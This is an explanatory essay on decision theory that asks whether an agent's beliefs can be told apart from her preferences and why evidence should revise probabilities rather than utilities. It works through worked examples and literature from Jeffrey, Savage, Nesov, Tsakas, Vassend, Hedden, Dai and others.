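Anna has the same preferences under both descriptions, including her preference for ice cream, but her apparent beliefs differ. The probability of a dry day is 0.5 under the original description and 0.625 under the new one. Her stock and the weather are independent under the original description, but under the new one her stock is evidence about the weather, since a dry day has probability 0.8 if she stocks ice cream and 1/3 if she stocks umbrellas.

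The transformation gives an observer less freedom in assigning probabilities than rescaling did. With these desirabilities, c must lie between −1/4 and 1/2, which keeps the probability of a dry day between 0.375 and 0.75. Bets alone would have allowed any value between zero and one. If Anna is neither pleased nor sorry to learn some proposition, its desirability equals V(T) and the transformation cannot change its probability. An observer can therefore find out how likely she thinks heads is on a coin toss whose outcome she does not care about.

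All the probabilities are unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any c other than zero would then make some probability negative. It is hard to tell from an agent's preferences when desirability is unlimited in this way. Broome notes that having no best and no worst proposition is not enough, and he finds Jeffrey's exact condition hard to grasp intuitively.

Savage's theory determines probabilities more tightly than Jeffrey's because it requires the agent to rank more things, including gambles that attach any outcome to any state. Some of these gambles are impossible. In Broome's example, the agent has to imagine being offered a gamble in which a coin toss decides whether tomorrow's weather is fine. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his own theory was that an agent can keep her actual beliefs about what causes what.

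Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, supplies the missing information in a different way, by starting from an agent's preferences together with her judgements about which propositions are more likely than others. The probabilities are then unique. In Anna's case, a single judgement that a dry day and a wet one are equally likely would force c to be zero. Joyce thinks it a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire, so he does not mind starting from more than preferences. However, his result does not help an observer who has only choices to go on.

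### Nesov's version

Vladimir Nesov, whose exchange with Richard Ngo is the source of the claim about updating and caring, had arrived at the same transformation in 2009. He shifted and rescaled utilities so that they were all positive and averaged one, then defined Q(A) as P(A) times the expected utility of A. Like P, Q obeys the laws of probability, and the agent prefers whichever event has the higher ratio Q(A) / P(A). P and Q can be mixed to get a new pair that gives the same preferences. Nesov concluded that nothing in the mathematics marks P as the part that represents knowledge, and that choosing a prior is part of specifying what an agent prefers.

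Updating also treats P and Q alike. When the agent learns E, it discards everything outside E from both and ranks events by the ratio of what remains. The agent makes the same choices whichever description one starts from. If Anna learns that it will be dry, for example, she prefers ice cream to umbrellas by 4 to −2 under the first description and by 2 to −4 under the second.

A reader objected that Nesov had merely given the name "probability" to a combination of probability and utility, leaving ordinary probability unchanged. The objection is fair if we can know Anna's beliefs apart from her preferences. If we know only her preferences, we cannot tell which of the two descriptions is the ordinary one.

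Nesov thought that only some priors are compatible with a given set of preferences. Suppose an agent prefers world a to world b, and b to world c. If the worlds are equally probable, she must also prefer "a or c" to "b or c". If she prefers "b or c" instead, no utility function fits her choices with equal probabilities. But she could give a, b and c probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and utilities of 3, 2 and 0. Then "a or c" is worth 0.75 and "b or c" is worth about 1.33.

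### Finding beliefs with more data

Tsakas tries to recover beliefs from choices without assuming that the agent values money equally in every state. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas 2021) gives a method for finding only whether a reported probability is too high or too low. Suppose an experimenter asks a Democrat how likely her party's candidate is to win an election and pays her for accuracy with chances to win a prize. The experimenter then lets her choose between two coin tosses. In the first, she gets the prize and the experimenter donates to the candidate's campaign if the coin lands heads, and neither happens if it lands tails. In the second, she gets the prize on heads and the campaign gets the donation on tails.

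If she values the prize more when her candidate wins, she will choose the first toss, because it pairs the prize with the donation, which makes a win more likely. The same preference leads her to overstate the probability of a win, so choosing the first toss shows that her report was too high. Choosing the second shows that it was too low, and indifference shows that it was accurate.

The 2023 paper recovers the probability itself by adding a second uncertain fact, which Tsakas calls a *proxy*, and using bets on that fact. In the main example, the paralysed man is enrolled in a clinical trial without knowing it and has an equal chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. His wife knows these chances but not which treatment he got.

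The experimenter first offers her bets on the treatment that pay only if he recovers. Money may be worth far more to her in that case, but it is worth the same whether he recovered with the drug or with the placebo, so its value cancels out. Suppose these bets show that, if he recovers, she thinks there is an 80% chance that he had the drug. Similar bets that pay only if he stays paralysed give a figure of 40%. Her overall probability for the drug must be the 50% that the experimenter told her, so if x is her probability of recovery,

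0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5,

and x is 0.25. This gives her probability for every combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The 25% includes the help he may get from the drug. The placebo does nothing, so her probability that he would recover without the trial equals her probability that he recovers on the placebo, which is 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%. She is therefore the pessimist, and her indifference about the insurance implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

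Tsakas's theorem extends this to any finite number of states. It needs four conditions:

- once the agent knows the state, she does not care about the proxy;
- some result of the proxy, here the placebo, leaves her belief about the state as it would have been without the proxy;
- her overall probabilities for the proxy match known objective chances;
- her probabilities for the proxy given each state are linearly independent, meaning that none of these sets of probabilities is a weighted sum of the others.

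If the first three hold, the bets determine her belief uniquely if and only if the fourth also holds. This is because the objective chances must be an average of her probabilities given each state, weighted by her probabilities for the states, and linear independence ensures that only one set of weights works. If she had answered 50% in both cases above, every x would have solved the equation.

Bets can test the fourth condition if the first is true, but they cannot verify the first three. This matters because the method still assumes state-independent utility, though in a narrower form. Suppose the wife values money twice as much if her husband had the drug, perhaps because its side effects are expensive to treat. She would make the same bets if her probabilities for the drug were 2/3 given recovery and 1/4 given paralysis. The equation then gives x = 0.6, and her probability of recovery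 without the drug is 40% instead of 10%.

Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, which lets a researcher replace an implausible assumption with a more plausible one. The experimenter can choose the proxy to suit the case. If no trial is available, the wife could hear an encouraging prognosis from a doctor who is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. It is easier to believe that she does not care whether an expert or a charlatan was right about her husband than that she does not care whether he recovers.

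### Before and after the evidence

Now consider an observer who sees the wife's bets, waits while she learns something, and then sees her bets again. At first she will bet on recovery at odds of 9 to 1. These odds are the product of two ratios:

(probability of recovery / probability of paralysis) × (value of $1 if he recovers / value of $1 if he does not).

Then a doctor tests her husband's nerves, and her betting odds on his recovery quadruple to 36 to 1. Perhaps the result was four times as likely if he was going to recover as if he was not. Or she may have learned nothing from it, but come to value money if he recovers four times as much as before, relative to money if he stays paralysed.

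If the observer assumes that the agent's values have stayed the same, the change in the odds measures the strength of the evidence. Nau shows that betting rates follow Bayes' rule without anyone having to identify the agent's true prior, as long as she cannot influence the test and cares about its result only for what it indicates about recovery. But the observer still does not know whether her probability rose from 10% to 31% or from 90% to 97%. Tsakas also assumes that new information changes beliefs and not tastes. He takes this from the Bayesian framework he works in and does not infer it from choices.

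The observer could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the proxy method after the test, with a new trial that met the same conditions. If her beliefs had changed, the method would give a probability of 31%, and money would still be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered as if he did not. If her values had changed, the method would again give 10%, and money would be worth 324 times as much to her if he recovered.

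The method fails, however, when the evidence rules a possibility out. Suppose that in the first trial the wife learns for certain that her husband will recover. Compare her with a wife who learns nothing but no longer cares about money if he stays paralysed. Neither cares about bets that pay only if he stays paralysed, so the observer cannot obtain the 40% figure. Both will bet on the drug as if it had a probability of 80%. The wife who learned of the recovery does give it that probability, because the recovery is evidence that he had the drug. The other wife still thinks the drug and the placebo equally likely, but she bets at 80% because the money matters to her only if he recovers. To tell them apart, the observer would have to know whether the wife still gives the drug a probability of 50%, which is one of the conditions that the observer cannot verify from bets.

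## Reasons to revise beliefs and leave desires fixed

Unlike an observer, the wife can presumably tell whether she has learned something or has come to care about different things. But after learning something, she still has to decide how to take account of it. If she could make the same choices by revising her utilities, it is unclear why she should revise her probabilities instead.

Olav Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, treats this question as a puzzle because the formal theory allows an agent to update her utilities and leave her probabilities alone. Vassend also thinks there are good arguments for updating utilities. He concludes that nothing justifies updating beliefs but not desires in response to evidence, and that this raises a further puzzle. If he is right, the usual practice of updating only beliefs looks like a convention, unless something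 outside the formal theory supports it.

### Putting the evidence into the utilities

An agent who wants to keep her prior can replace her utilities with

U′(a, w) = U(a, w) × P(w | E) / P(w).

When she multiplies U′ by P(w) to calculate an expected utility, P(w) cancels, leaving the expected utility that an updated agent would calculate. At Anna's stall, a reliable forecast of dry weather doubles her utilities in sun and cloud and reduces those in rain to zero. Ice cream is then worth 0.2 × 200 + 0.3 × 40 = 52 and umbrellas 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 28, the same values she would get by conditionalizing.

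By Bayes' rule, the factor P(w | E) / P(w) equals P(E | w) / P(E). It is above one in worlds where the evidence was more likely than Anna expected and below one where it was less likely. So the method also works for evidence that doesn't rule out any worlds.

One common defence of conditionalization gives an agent no reason to prefer it to rescaling her utilities. The defence is that, judged by her prior, she can expect to do at least as well by planning to conditionalize as by any other plan. But if she plans to rescale her utilities instead, she will take the same actions, so she can expect to do equally well.

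### Which changes of desire can stand in for evidence

If an update is represented as a change in utilities with beliefs held fixed, the new utilities have to depend on the state of the world. Suppose Anna thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not. One ticket pays her $1 if it is dry and costs her $1 if it rains, and another does the opposite. If the value of a dollar does not depend on the weather, the tickets are equally good, however much she cares about money. A forecast of dry weather should make her prefer the first ticket, but a change in her general attitude to money cannot produce that preference.

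Changes of desire are also more varied than changes of belief. *Utility vs Probability*, a blog post on controlling AI systems, considers a designer who wants an AI to act as if the odds of some event were twice what the AI believes. Giving it false beliefs could be dangerous, partly because they might not last. The designer can instead double the AI's utilities in every world where the event happens. A reader of the post asked when such substitutions are possible, and found that a change in probabilities often can't replace a change in utilities. It can't if the agent's old and new utilities favour different actions within a single world.

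For example, Anna might come to hate selling ice cream so much that she would rather stock umbrellas even in the sun. If she stocked umbrellas only because she thought rain was very likely, she would go back to ice cream on learning for certain that the day would be sunny. Evidence multiplies everything at stake in a world by the same number, so it cannot reverse her ranking of two actions in that world.

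This gives some reason to keep a separate record of evidence. Anna could store the multipliers in her utility function, but unlike her other desires, they would depend on what she had observed and how likely that observation was in each world. They would also be the same for ice cream, umbrellas and anything else she might sell.

Rescaling also gives the wrong result if the agent can influence the event. Suppose Anna has a day off and doesn't care whether it rains. We can give both kinds of weather a utility of 0, or give both a utility of 10, since utility has no natural zero. If we double her utilities in rainy worlds to imitate evidence of rain, she stays indifferent on the first scale. On the second, rain is worth 20 and dry weather 10, so she would pay somebody to seed the clouds, even though evidence that rain is likely would not make her want it.

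*Utility vs Probability* suggests adding a constant to the agent's utilities, either for the outcomes where an event happens or for those where it doesn't, so that the agent expects the same utility in both cases. An agent who revises her probabilities instead needs no such constant. Choosing the constant requires the agent's probabilities, and the expected utilities may stop being equal when the agent learns more. For example, an AI that was indifferent about a coin toss would prefer tails if it learned that somebody it dislikes had bet on heads.

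### Whether later evidence exposes the difference

Even if rescaling works for the choice at hand, it might fail when the next piece of evidence arrives. A comment under the blog post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* makes this objection with the example of a startup that has a 10% chance of making $9 billion. The commenter would be more comfortable thinking of it as a 90% chance of making $1 billion, which gives the same expected profit. Then evidence arrives that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed as if it will fail. The true probability rises from 10% to about 18%, but the substitute rises only from 90% to about 95%. To match the true increase in expected profit, the substitute would have to rise to 164%.

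A choice between a venture and a safe alternative can test the objection. The venture is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and its probability of success is 0.1. The alternative is worth 15 either way. At first the venture's expected value is 10, so the agent takes the alternative. After evidence that favours success by 2 to 1, the venture's expected value is 18.2 and she switches.

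We could also describe her as giving success a probability of 0.9 and a utility of 100/9. The venture is again initially worth 10. After the same evidence it is worth only 10.5, so if the alternative is still worth 15, she doesn't switch.

But this description rescales only the venture's utilities. We multiplied the probability of success by 9, so we have to divide every utility in that world by 9, including that of the safe alternative. We also divided the probability of failure by 9, so we have to multiply every utility in that world by 9. The safe alternative is then worth 15/9 if the venture would have succeeded and 135 if it would have failed. Its expected utility is 15 before the evidence and 8.7 after it.

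| | Probability of success | Venture | Safe alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before evidence | 0.1 | 10 | 15 | Safe |
| Original, after evidence | 0.182 | 18.2 | 15 | Venture |
| Only the venture rescaled, after evidence | 0.947 | 10.5 | 15 | Safe |
| Everything rescaled, after evidence | 0.947 | 10.5 | 8.7 | Venture |

With everything rescaled, the agent switches just as she did under the original description. The venture beats the alternative by the same ratio in both cases, about 1.21 to 1. The ratios will also match after any further evidence, provided that each world's likelihood for that evidence is the same under both descriptions. Bayes' rule multiplies each world's probability by that likelihood and divides by a total. The total differs between the descriptions, but it is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the ranking. The probability of 164% appears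 only if we keep the venture at its original value, but her choice depends only on how the venture compares with the alternative.

Traders often use this kind of rescaling. According to *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, they often price financial products as if losses were more likely than they really are, because it makes the mathematics easier. Suppose an investor gives a crash a probability of 10% and values a dollar three times as much in a crash as otherwise. She can price every asset as if dollars always had the same value and a crash had a probability of 25%. If she then gets evidence that favours a crash by 2 to 1, she gets the same prices whether she updates the 25% directly to 40%, or updates her real probability to 18.2% and keeps valuing a dollar three times as much in a crash.

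The same post describes two imaginary billionaires for whom the equivalence does fail. April and Autumn both used to fund malaria nets. They thought research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) had a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. April now thinks the chance is 10%. Autumn still thinks it is 0.001%, but new moral arguments have convinced her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now values the research at a billion lives, and the post concludes that they will make the same funding decisions and that behaviour alone cannot distinguish them.

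That is true of the decision they face now. But suppose they then see a result that is a thousand times as likely if the research will work than if it won't. April's probability rises to about 99%, and she values the research at 9.9 billion lives. Autumn's probability rises to about 1%, and she values it at 990 billion. If a rival project were certain to save 100 billion lives, April would fund the rival and Autumn would not. Autumn had raised the value of only one outcome, as people usually do when their morals change. To imitate April's change of belief, she would also have had to make how much she cared about malaria nets depend on whether alignment research would work.

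The equivalence therefore survives later evidence, but an agent must do a lot of work to maintain it. The comment about the startup gives two practical reasons not to try. First, a person with a limited model of the world cannot change one probability without disturbing others. For example, a founder who believes in a 90% chance of success might draw conclusions about how easy it is to find customers. Second, nobody knows a better way to find the right combination of probability and utility than to get each right separately.

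An agent also has to avoid using both methods at once. If she raises the probability of the venture's success from 0.1 to 0.182 and also applies the formula for U′ to her utilities, she counts the evidence twice and will act as if it favoured success by 4 to 1. If the safe alternative paid 25, she would wrongly choose the venture. When evidence only rules worlds out, as the reliable forecast did, counting it twice does no harm, because both methods give those worlds no weight and leave the relative weights of the others unchanged.

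### A norm against changing desires

Michael Nielsen replied to Vassend in *Preference Change and Utility Conditionalization* (2022). The philosopher Brian Hedden uses "utility conditionalization" for a norm that would forbid Vassend's alternative by requiring an agent's *ultimate preferences* (her preferences between completely specified possible worlds) to stay the same over time.

The norm still allows most everyday desires to change. When Anna hears that it will be dry, the value she puts on stocking ice cream rises from 21 to 52. She has changed how likely she thinks each complete possibility is, but not how much she values it. If she rescales her utilities instead, her ultimate preferences do change. For her, the value of a rainy day with umbrellas in stock falls from 90 to 0, and that of a cloudy one rises from 40 to 80.

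Changes in ultimate preferences can lead people to defeat their own purposes. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist but knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He can commit $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes now, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to make the donation open to him, whatever he does at the other age. But the two donations cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both. David Lewis gave a similar argument for conditionalization, in which an agent who updates in some other way accepts a series of bets that is certain to lose her money.

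This kind of argument does not count against an agent who rescales her utilities in response to evidence. She makes the same choices as a conditionalizing agent, so she accepts no losing series of bets that that agent would refuse. The nobleman's trouble comes from a change of values that is not a response to evidence.

Hedden himself does not think such cases show irrationality. In his view, an agent can choose only among the decisions she can make now, so rational requirements apply to those decisions and not to whole sequences of actions. He rejects both conditionalization and utility conditionalization because they tie what an agent should think now to what she thought before. Conditionalization also gives no guidance to someone who has forgotten some of her evidence.

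He would replace both rules with requirements that apply at a single time. On his view, there is one rational prior, and an agent's probabilities should always equal that prior conditionalized on all the evidence she now has. In *Replacing Diachronic Principles* (2015), a chapter of his book on the subject, he tentatively extends this approach to preferences, proposing that an agent ought to prefer A to B if and only if she believes A is better. So if only one set of beliefs is rational given her evidence, only one set of preferences is rational too.

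This would settle Vassend's question, since Anna would be irrational to keep giving rain a probability of one half after the forecast, whatever she did with her utilities. But it would do so by requiring the usual answer. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book, complains that the rule for beliefs basically tells us to have the credences we rationally ought to have. The case for unique preferences seems weaker still. Hedden suggests that the basic facts about value can plausibly be known without evidence and that an ideally rational agent would be certain of all of them. Lenman finds this argument far too quick for so strong a conclusion, and doubts that any interesting facts about value are independent of human nature and society.

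### Accuracy

Philosophers have also tried to justify conditionalization by what it does for an agent's beliefs. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, argue that it maximizes expected epistemic utility, which measures how well an agent's credences represent the world. Before receiving any evidence, the agent uses her prior to judge which rule for responding to it will give her the best credences on average.

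We can apply this to Anna's stall with the squared-error score used earlier, where zero is perfect. Before she hears whether it will be dry or wet, her expected score is −0.62 if she plans to keep her prior whatever she hears, and −0.24 if she plans to conditionalize. If she keeps her prior but rescales her utilities, she will make as much money as if she had conditionalized, an average of $71 under the best policy, but her beliefs about the weather will be much less accurate.

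Accuracy therefore gives Anna a reason to revise her beliefs, even though money does not. The strength of this reason depends on whether she values accuracy for its own sake. If she cares only about profit, a less accurate view of the weather loses her no money as long as she rescales correctly. The argument also assumes that she should judge rules by their expected score. In *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) point out that many philosophers consider expected utility theory too restrictive about risk, and investigate which ways of updating are supported by accuracy without that theory.

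On Gallow's account of learning, a change in the agent's values is the reason for a change in her beliefs. But Anna still ends up with new probabilities, so the account does not support leaving her beliefs unchanged.

### Evidence that other people can use

Anna's neighbour Ben grows vegetables. He can pay $18 to irrigate, which will save him $30 if tomorrow is dry and nothing if it rains. Like Anna, he gives rain a probability of one half, so he expects irrigating to save him only $15, and he doesn't do it. Then Anna sees a forecast that is twice as likely before a dry day as before a rainy one.

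The forecast raises the probability of a dry day to two thirds. For Anna, umbrellas are still worth more than ice cream, about $49 compared with $31, so she changes nothing. But irrigation is now worth $20 to Ben, and he should pay for it. If Anna tells him only what she will stock, or how much she now wants each outcome, he may not learn anything useful. He needs to know how strongly the forecast favours dry weather, which he can combine with his own prior and aims.

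Anna could still help Ben if she kept her probabilities fixed, provided she remembered how much the forecast had multiplied her utilities in each kind of weather. Ben needs only the ratio between those multipliers, which is 2 to 1. But she would have to separate it from everything else she cares about before passing it on. If she records the evidence in her probabilities instead, she can share it with people whose aims are very different from hers.

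Most people would add that evidence doesn't bear on what to care about. Suppose a good but fallible forecaster lowers Anna's probability of rain to 0.1 and she stocks ice cream, but it rains and she loses $10. If she conditionalized on the forecast, she minds the loss as much as she would have before. If she instead multiplied her utilities in rainy worlds by 0.2, she minds it only a fifth as much. But the forecast gave her a reason to expect dry weather, and no reason to care less about losing $10 if it rained.

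Someone who agrees with Vassend could reply that this intuition merely repeats the convention he is questioning. But the intuition concerns a difference between the two versions of Anna that remains even when they make the same choices.

### Probability as a measure of caring

Some people would draw the line between belief and desire in another place. Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, asked in 2009 what the probabilities of whole possible worlds could mean. His post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers four answers:

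- only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is;
- all possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one I am in;
- worlds differ in how real they are, and probabilities measure this;
- all possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much I care about each.

Dai's difficulty with all four is that the prior seems arbitrary. It is supposed to describe a state of total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. For example, if we suppose that a universal computer produced our world by running a random program, we still have to choose which universal computer. Different ones favour different worlds, and at this stage we have no evidence for choosing between them. Evolution may have built a useful prior into our genes, but if so it did this by something like Bayesian updating, and we can ask whether the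 prior it started from was arbitrary too.

Dai leans towards the fourth answer because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. That answer also fits his view that ordinary Bayesian updating is an approximation to updateless decision theory that works in most situations.

Someone can care more about a world, in this sense, without wanting it to be the real one. If Anna cares four times as much about dry worlds as about rainy ones, she would rather receive a dollar in a dry world, but she need not be pleased to find that it is dry. The weight multiplies what is at stake in a world, whereas a wish for dry weather would add to the utility of every dry world, whatever she did there.

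A reader of Dai's post objected that if only preference decides between priors, we might as well choose a pleasant one. An atheist and a creationist would then differ only in taste, and anybody could adopt a "wishful thinking" prior on which everything turns out well. One reply was that people cannot choose how much weight they give each possible world, any more than they can make themselves happy by assigning infinite utility to everything. They already care about many worlds, including some that are hard to improve, and they still need to reason correctly to achieve what they care about.

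In another reply, the reader was asked whether a conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real would lead him to put all his money into lottery tickets, for the sake of the worlds where he wins. If his behaviour would hardly change, he already cares more about simple, regular worlds than about convenient ones. The reader agreed that this was a good point, but thought there would still be a question about what he would actually experience. Wishful thinking had failed when he tried it in the past.

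On this view, people can still be wrong about ordinary probabilities. Someone who gives a fair-looking coin an even chance of heads has usually inferred this from a more general expectation that coins will behave as they have in the past. If she has overlooked a sign that the coin is biased, she is mistaken by her own standards. Only the most basic weights, from which she derives the others, are beyond this kind of criticism. Two people whose basic weights differ might reason perfectly from the same evidence and still disagree about the coin, with nothing further to settle which of them is right.

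Dai's proposal does not support rescaling utilities whenever evidence arrives. Under the formula for U′, Anna cares less about rainy worlds once she has heard the forecast, whereas under Dai's fourth answer she cares about them as much as before. She learns from the forecast only that what she stocks today will make no difference in those worlds.

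## Preferences about ruled-out possibilities: changed, undefined or kept

Once Anna knows that tomorrow will be dry, what would have happened in the rain doesn't affect what she stocks. She may still have preferences about rainy days or she may have lost them, but her choices at the stall are the same either way.

An updated agent satisfies consequentialism, which Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) state as an axiom in *Inertial Updating*. Under this axiom, an agent who has learned E is indifferent between two options that have the same outcome in every world in E. Suppose Anna can choose one of two free tickets on her die. Both pay $12 on a six, and the second also pays $600 on a three. Before she hears about the roll, the second ticket is worth $100 more to her. After she hears "even", the axiom requires her to be indifferent between the two.

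The odd faces are now a null event for Anna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a null event, intuitively, as one the agent is certain will not occur. But if Anna has only stopped caring about odd faces, she is not certain that they won't come up. Savage's third postulate is meant to exclude state-dependent utilities, but it does not rule out her preferences because it makes an exception for null events.

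Savage also assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that of any two options, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. In his theory, Anna is therefore indifferent about her winnings on a three after she hears "even". In Jeffrey's theory, she has no attitude to them, because an agent ranks only propositions with positive probability and "the face is a three and I win $600" has dropped out of her ranking. She still ranks the two tickets as equal, as she does in Savage's theory, because "I take the second ticket" has positive probability and its desirability is now an average over the even faces alone.

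### Indifference, gaps and dormant preferences

Let w be how much a dollar on a three matters to Anna, compared with a dollar on an even face. If she is indifferent about odd faces, w is 0. If she has kept her original preferences, w is 1, but her preferences about odd faces don't affect her choices because she adds up expected utility only over the worlds in E.

If Anna's preferences are undefined, no single value of w describes them. Nau represents incomplete preferences by a set of state-dependent expected utilities, and the agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every one of them. Anna's set might contain every value of w from −1 to 1. The second ticket is then better on some values and worse on others, so she has no preference between the tickets.

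Nau's version of the state-independence axiom would not allow such a large gap. If an agent prefers more money to less on even faces, the axiom requires her to consider more money at least as good as less on a three. Anna could still be undecided about how much the money matters, but w could not be negative. She would violate the axiom if she had no view on whether winning $600 on a three is good or bad.

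### Offering a penny

We can try to separate these states by paying Anna to change what happens in a world that she has ruled out. Suppose that after she hears "even", Omega, the reliable predictor from counterfactual mugging, offers her a penny. If the face had been a three, Omega would have predicted her answer and taken $600 from her if it predicted that she would accept. Under her prior, accepting changes her expected utility by

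0.5 × $0.01 − (1/6) × $600 × w = $0.005 − $100w.

If Anna is indifferent about odd faces, she gains half a cent and accepts. She also accepts if her preferences are dormant, because she leaves the three out of the sum. (An updateless agent counts the three and refuses.)

If w ranges from −1 to 1, accepting is better on some values and much worse on others. Anna has no preference, so she may refuse. She may still refuse if the payment is larger, since accepting is better on every value of w only if the payment exceeds $200. By contrast, an indifferent agent would accept for any payment above zero.

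However, Jeffrey's Anna takes the penny, even though she has no attitude to outcomes on a three. Accepting has positive probability, and she judges it by its outcomes on the even faces. A gap in an agent's preferences therefore makes her hesitate only if she insists on comparing whole options, including their outcomes in ruled-out worlds.

A single refusal does not prove that Anna has a gap either, because she might simply prefer to refuse. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, holds that no one-shot choice can separate indifference from incompleteness, but that sequences of trades can. Consider three tickets:

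| | Pays on any even face | Pays on a three |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $5 | $0 |
| Ticket B | $3 | $600 |
| Ticket C | $4 | $0 |

If Anna has a gap, she has no preference between A and B, or between B and C. She might therefore trade A for B and then B for C, and end up with a ticket worse than A by her own standards. If she is indifferent about odd faces, she refuses the first trade because B pays less on even faces. In Mandler's account, trades between options that an agent is truly indifferent about never lead her to an inferior outcome.

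Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, gives a related test, under which two options count as indifferent if the same alternatives are better than both and the same alternatives are worse than both. We can apply this test to Anna's two free tickets by adding a penny to the first ticket's payment on every even face. If she is indifferent about odd faces, the improved ticket is better than both originals. If she has a preference gap there, the improved ticket is better than the first original, but she still cannot compare it with the second.

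Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, likewise reject the common belief that revealed preferences must be complete. They weaken the standard consistency axiom for choices and show that an observer can then sometimes tell an indecisive agent from an indifferent one.

These tests work only if Anna treats her evidence as certain. If she thinks there is more than about one chance in 60,000 that the face is really a three, she will refuse to risk $600 for a penny even if she has updated in the ordinary way. The tests also cannot distinguish indifference from dormant preferences, since she would accept the penny and make the same trades in either case.

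### Taking the evidence back

Retracting the evidence can separate them. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, gives the example of a scientist who conditionalizes on the outcome of an experiment and later learns that her assistant misreported it. Suppose the outcome could be red or blue, and that her prior is:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis false | 0.1 | 0.4 |

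The assistant reports red, which raises the scientist's probability for the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8. She plans a follow-up study that will gain $10,000 if the hypothesis is true and lose $10,000 if it is false, so she expects to gain $6,000. Then the assistant admits that the outcome was blue.

If she stored only her conditionalized probabilities, she cannot use the correction. Blue has probability zero, so the formula for the probability of the hypothesis given blue is 0/0. If she stored her prior and a separate record of her evidence, she replaces "red" with "blue" in the record and calculates 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. She now expects the study to lose $6,000 and cancels it.

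Suppose instead that after the first report she kept her prior but stopped caring about the blue worlds. She also calculates 0.2, but she has just learned that she is in a world where she doesn't care what happens to her money, so she has no reason to cancel. Dominiak and colleagues rule out such an agent with an axiom requiring that, whatever an agent learns, she still prefers something to something else.

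The two tests together distinguish four agents:

| What the agent has outside E | Offered the penny | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Accepts | Has no reason to cancel |
| A gap, and she compares whole options | May refuse | May cancel or continue |
| Nothing, because she stored only her conditionalized probabilities | Accepts | Cannot calculate |
| Dormant preferences, with her prior and a record | Accepts | Cancels |

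A prior also lets an agent correct her mistakes. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* discusses rules like Hedden's, which conditionalize a fixed prior, or *ur-prior*, on all of an agent's current evidence. Suppose the scientist correctly heard "red" but forgot to update, so she still gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.5. She then gets independent evidence that favours it by 2 to 1. Conditionalizing her current credences would give 0.67, which preserves her mistake, whereas conditionalizing her ur-prior on both pieces of evidence would give the correct figure of 0.89.

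Jeffrey avoided the problem of retraction by arguing that empirical evidence rarely, if ever, justifies certainty. An agent who never gives any world probability zero can always raise that world's probability again. Rescorla doubts that Jeffrey's approach can completely replace ordinary conditionalization, because scientists rely so heavily on conditionalization. He would let an agent condition on events of probability zero, using conditional probabilities she already has.

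The agent's other probabilities do not determine her probabilities given a ruled-out possibility. After the report of red, her overall probability for the hypothesis is a weighted average of its probability given red, with weight one, and its probability given blue, with weight zero. Any probability given blue is consistent with this, so she has to store it separately. Rescorla considers this a minor drawback and proposes further norms for what an agent should believe when she stops being certain of something.

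### Beliefs after events of probability zero

A *conditional probability system* contains a probability distribution for every event the agent might learn, including events she considers impossible. In the 1930s, Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti had the idea of treating conditional probability as basic. Roger Myerson later applied it to game theory, where players need beliefs to decide what to do after a move they were sure nobody would make.

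Let P_E be the agent's distribution after learning E. If F is a part of E and w is a world in F, the system must satisfy

P_E(w) = P_F(w) × P_E(F).

If P_E(F) is positive, we can divide by it to get the usual rule for conditionalization. If it is zero, both sides are zero whatever P_F(w) is, so the equation does not constrain what the agent believes after moving from E to F.

Dominiak and colleagues show that such a system amounts to an ordered list of distributions. When the agent learns something, she conditionalizes the first distribution on the list that gives it positive probability. In their example, she tosses a coin and has this list:

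1. heads and tails each have probability 1/2;
2. one part of the coin's edge has probability 7/8, and a part that has worn thin has probability 1/8;
3. two marked spots where the coin might land each have probability 1/2.

At first she is certain that the coin landed heads or tails. If she learns that it landed on neither face, she moves to the second distribution. If she then learns that it did not land on the thicker part of the edge, she stays with the second distribution and becomes certain that it landed on the worn part. She uses the third distribution only if she learns that the coin did not land on the edge at all.

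Lexicographic probability systems also consist of a sequence of distributions, and *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* compares the two approaches. An agent could use later distributions to break ties as well as to respond to surprises. If Anna did this, with the even faces in her first distribution and the odd faces in her second, she would accept Omega's penny. But if Omega offered her nothing, she would refuse, because accepting would make her worse off on a three. Her preference about the ruled-out world would affect her choices only in exact ties. Even this violates consequentialism, which requires her to be indifferent in those cases.

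### How agents respond to surprises

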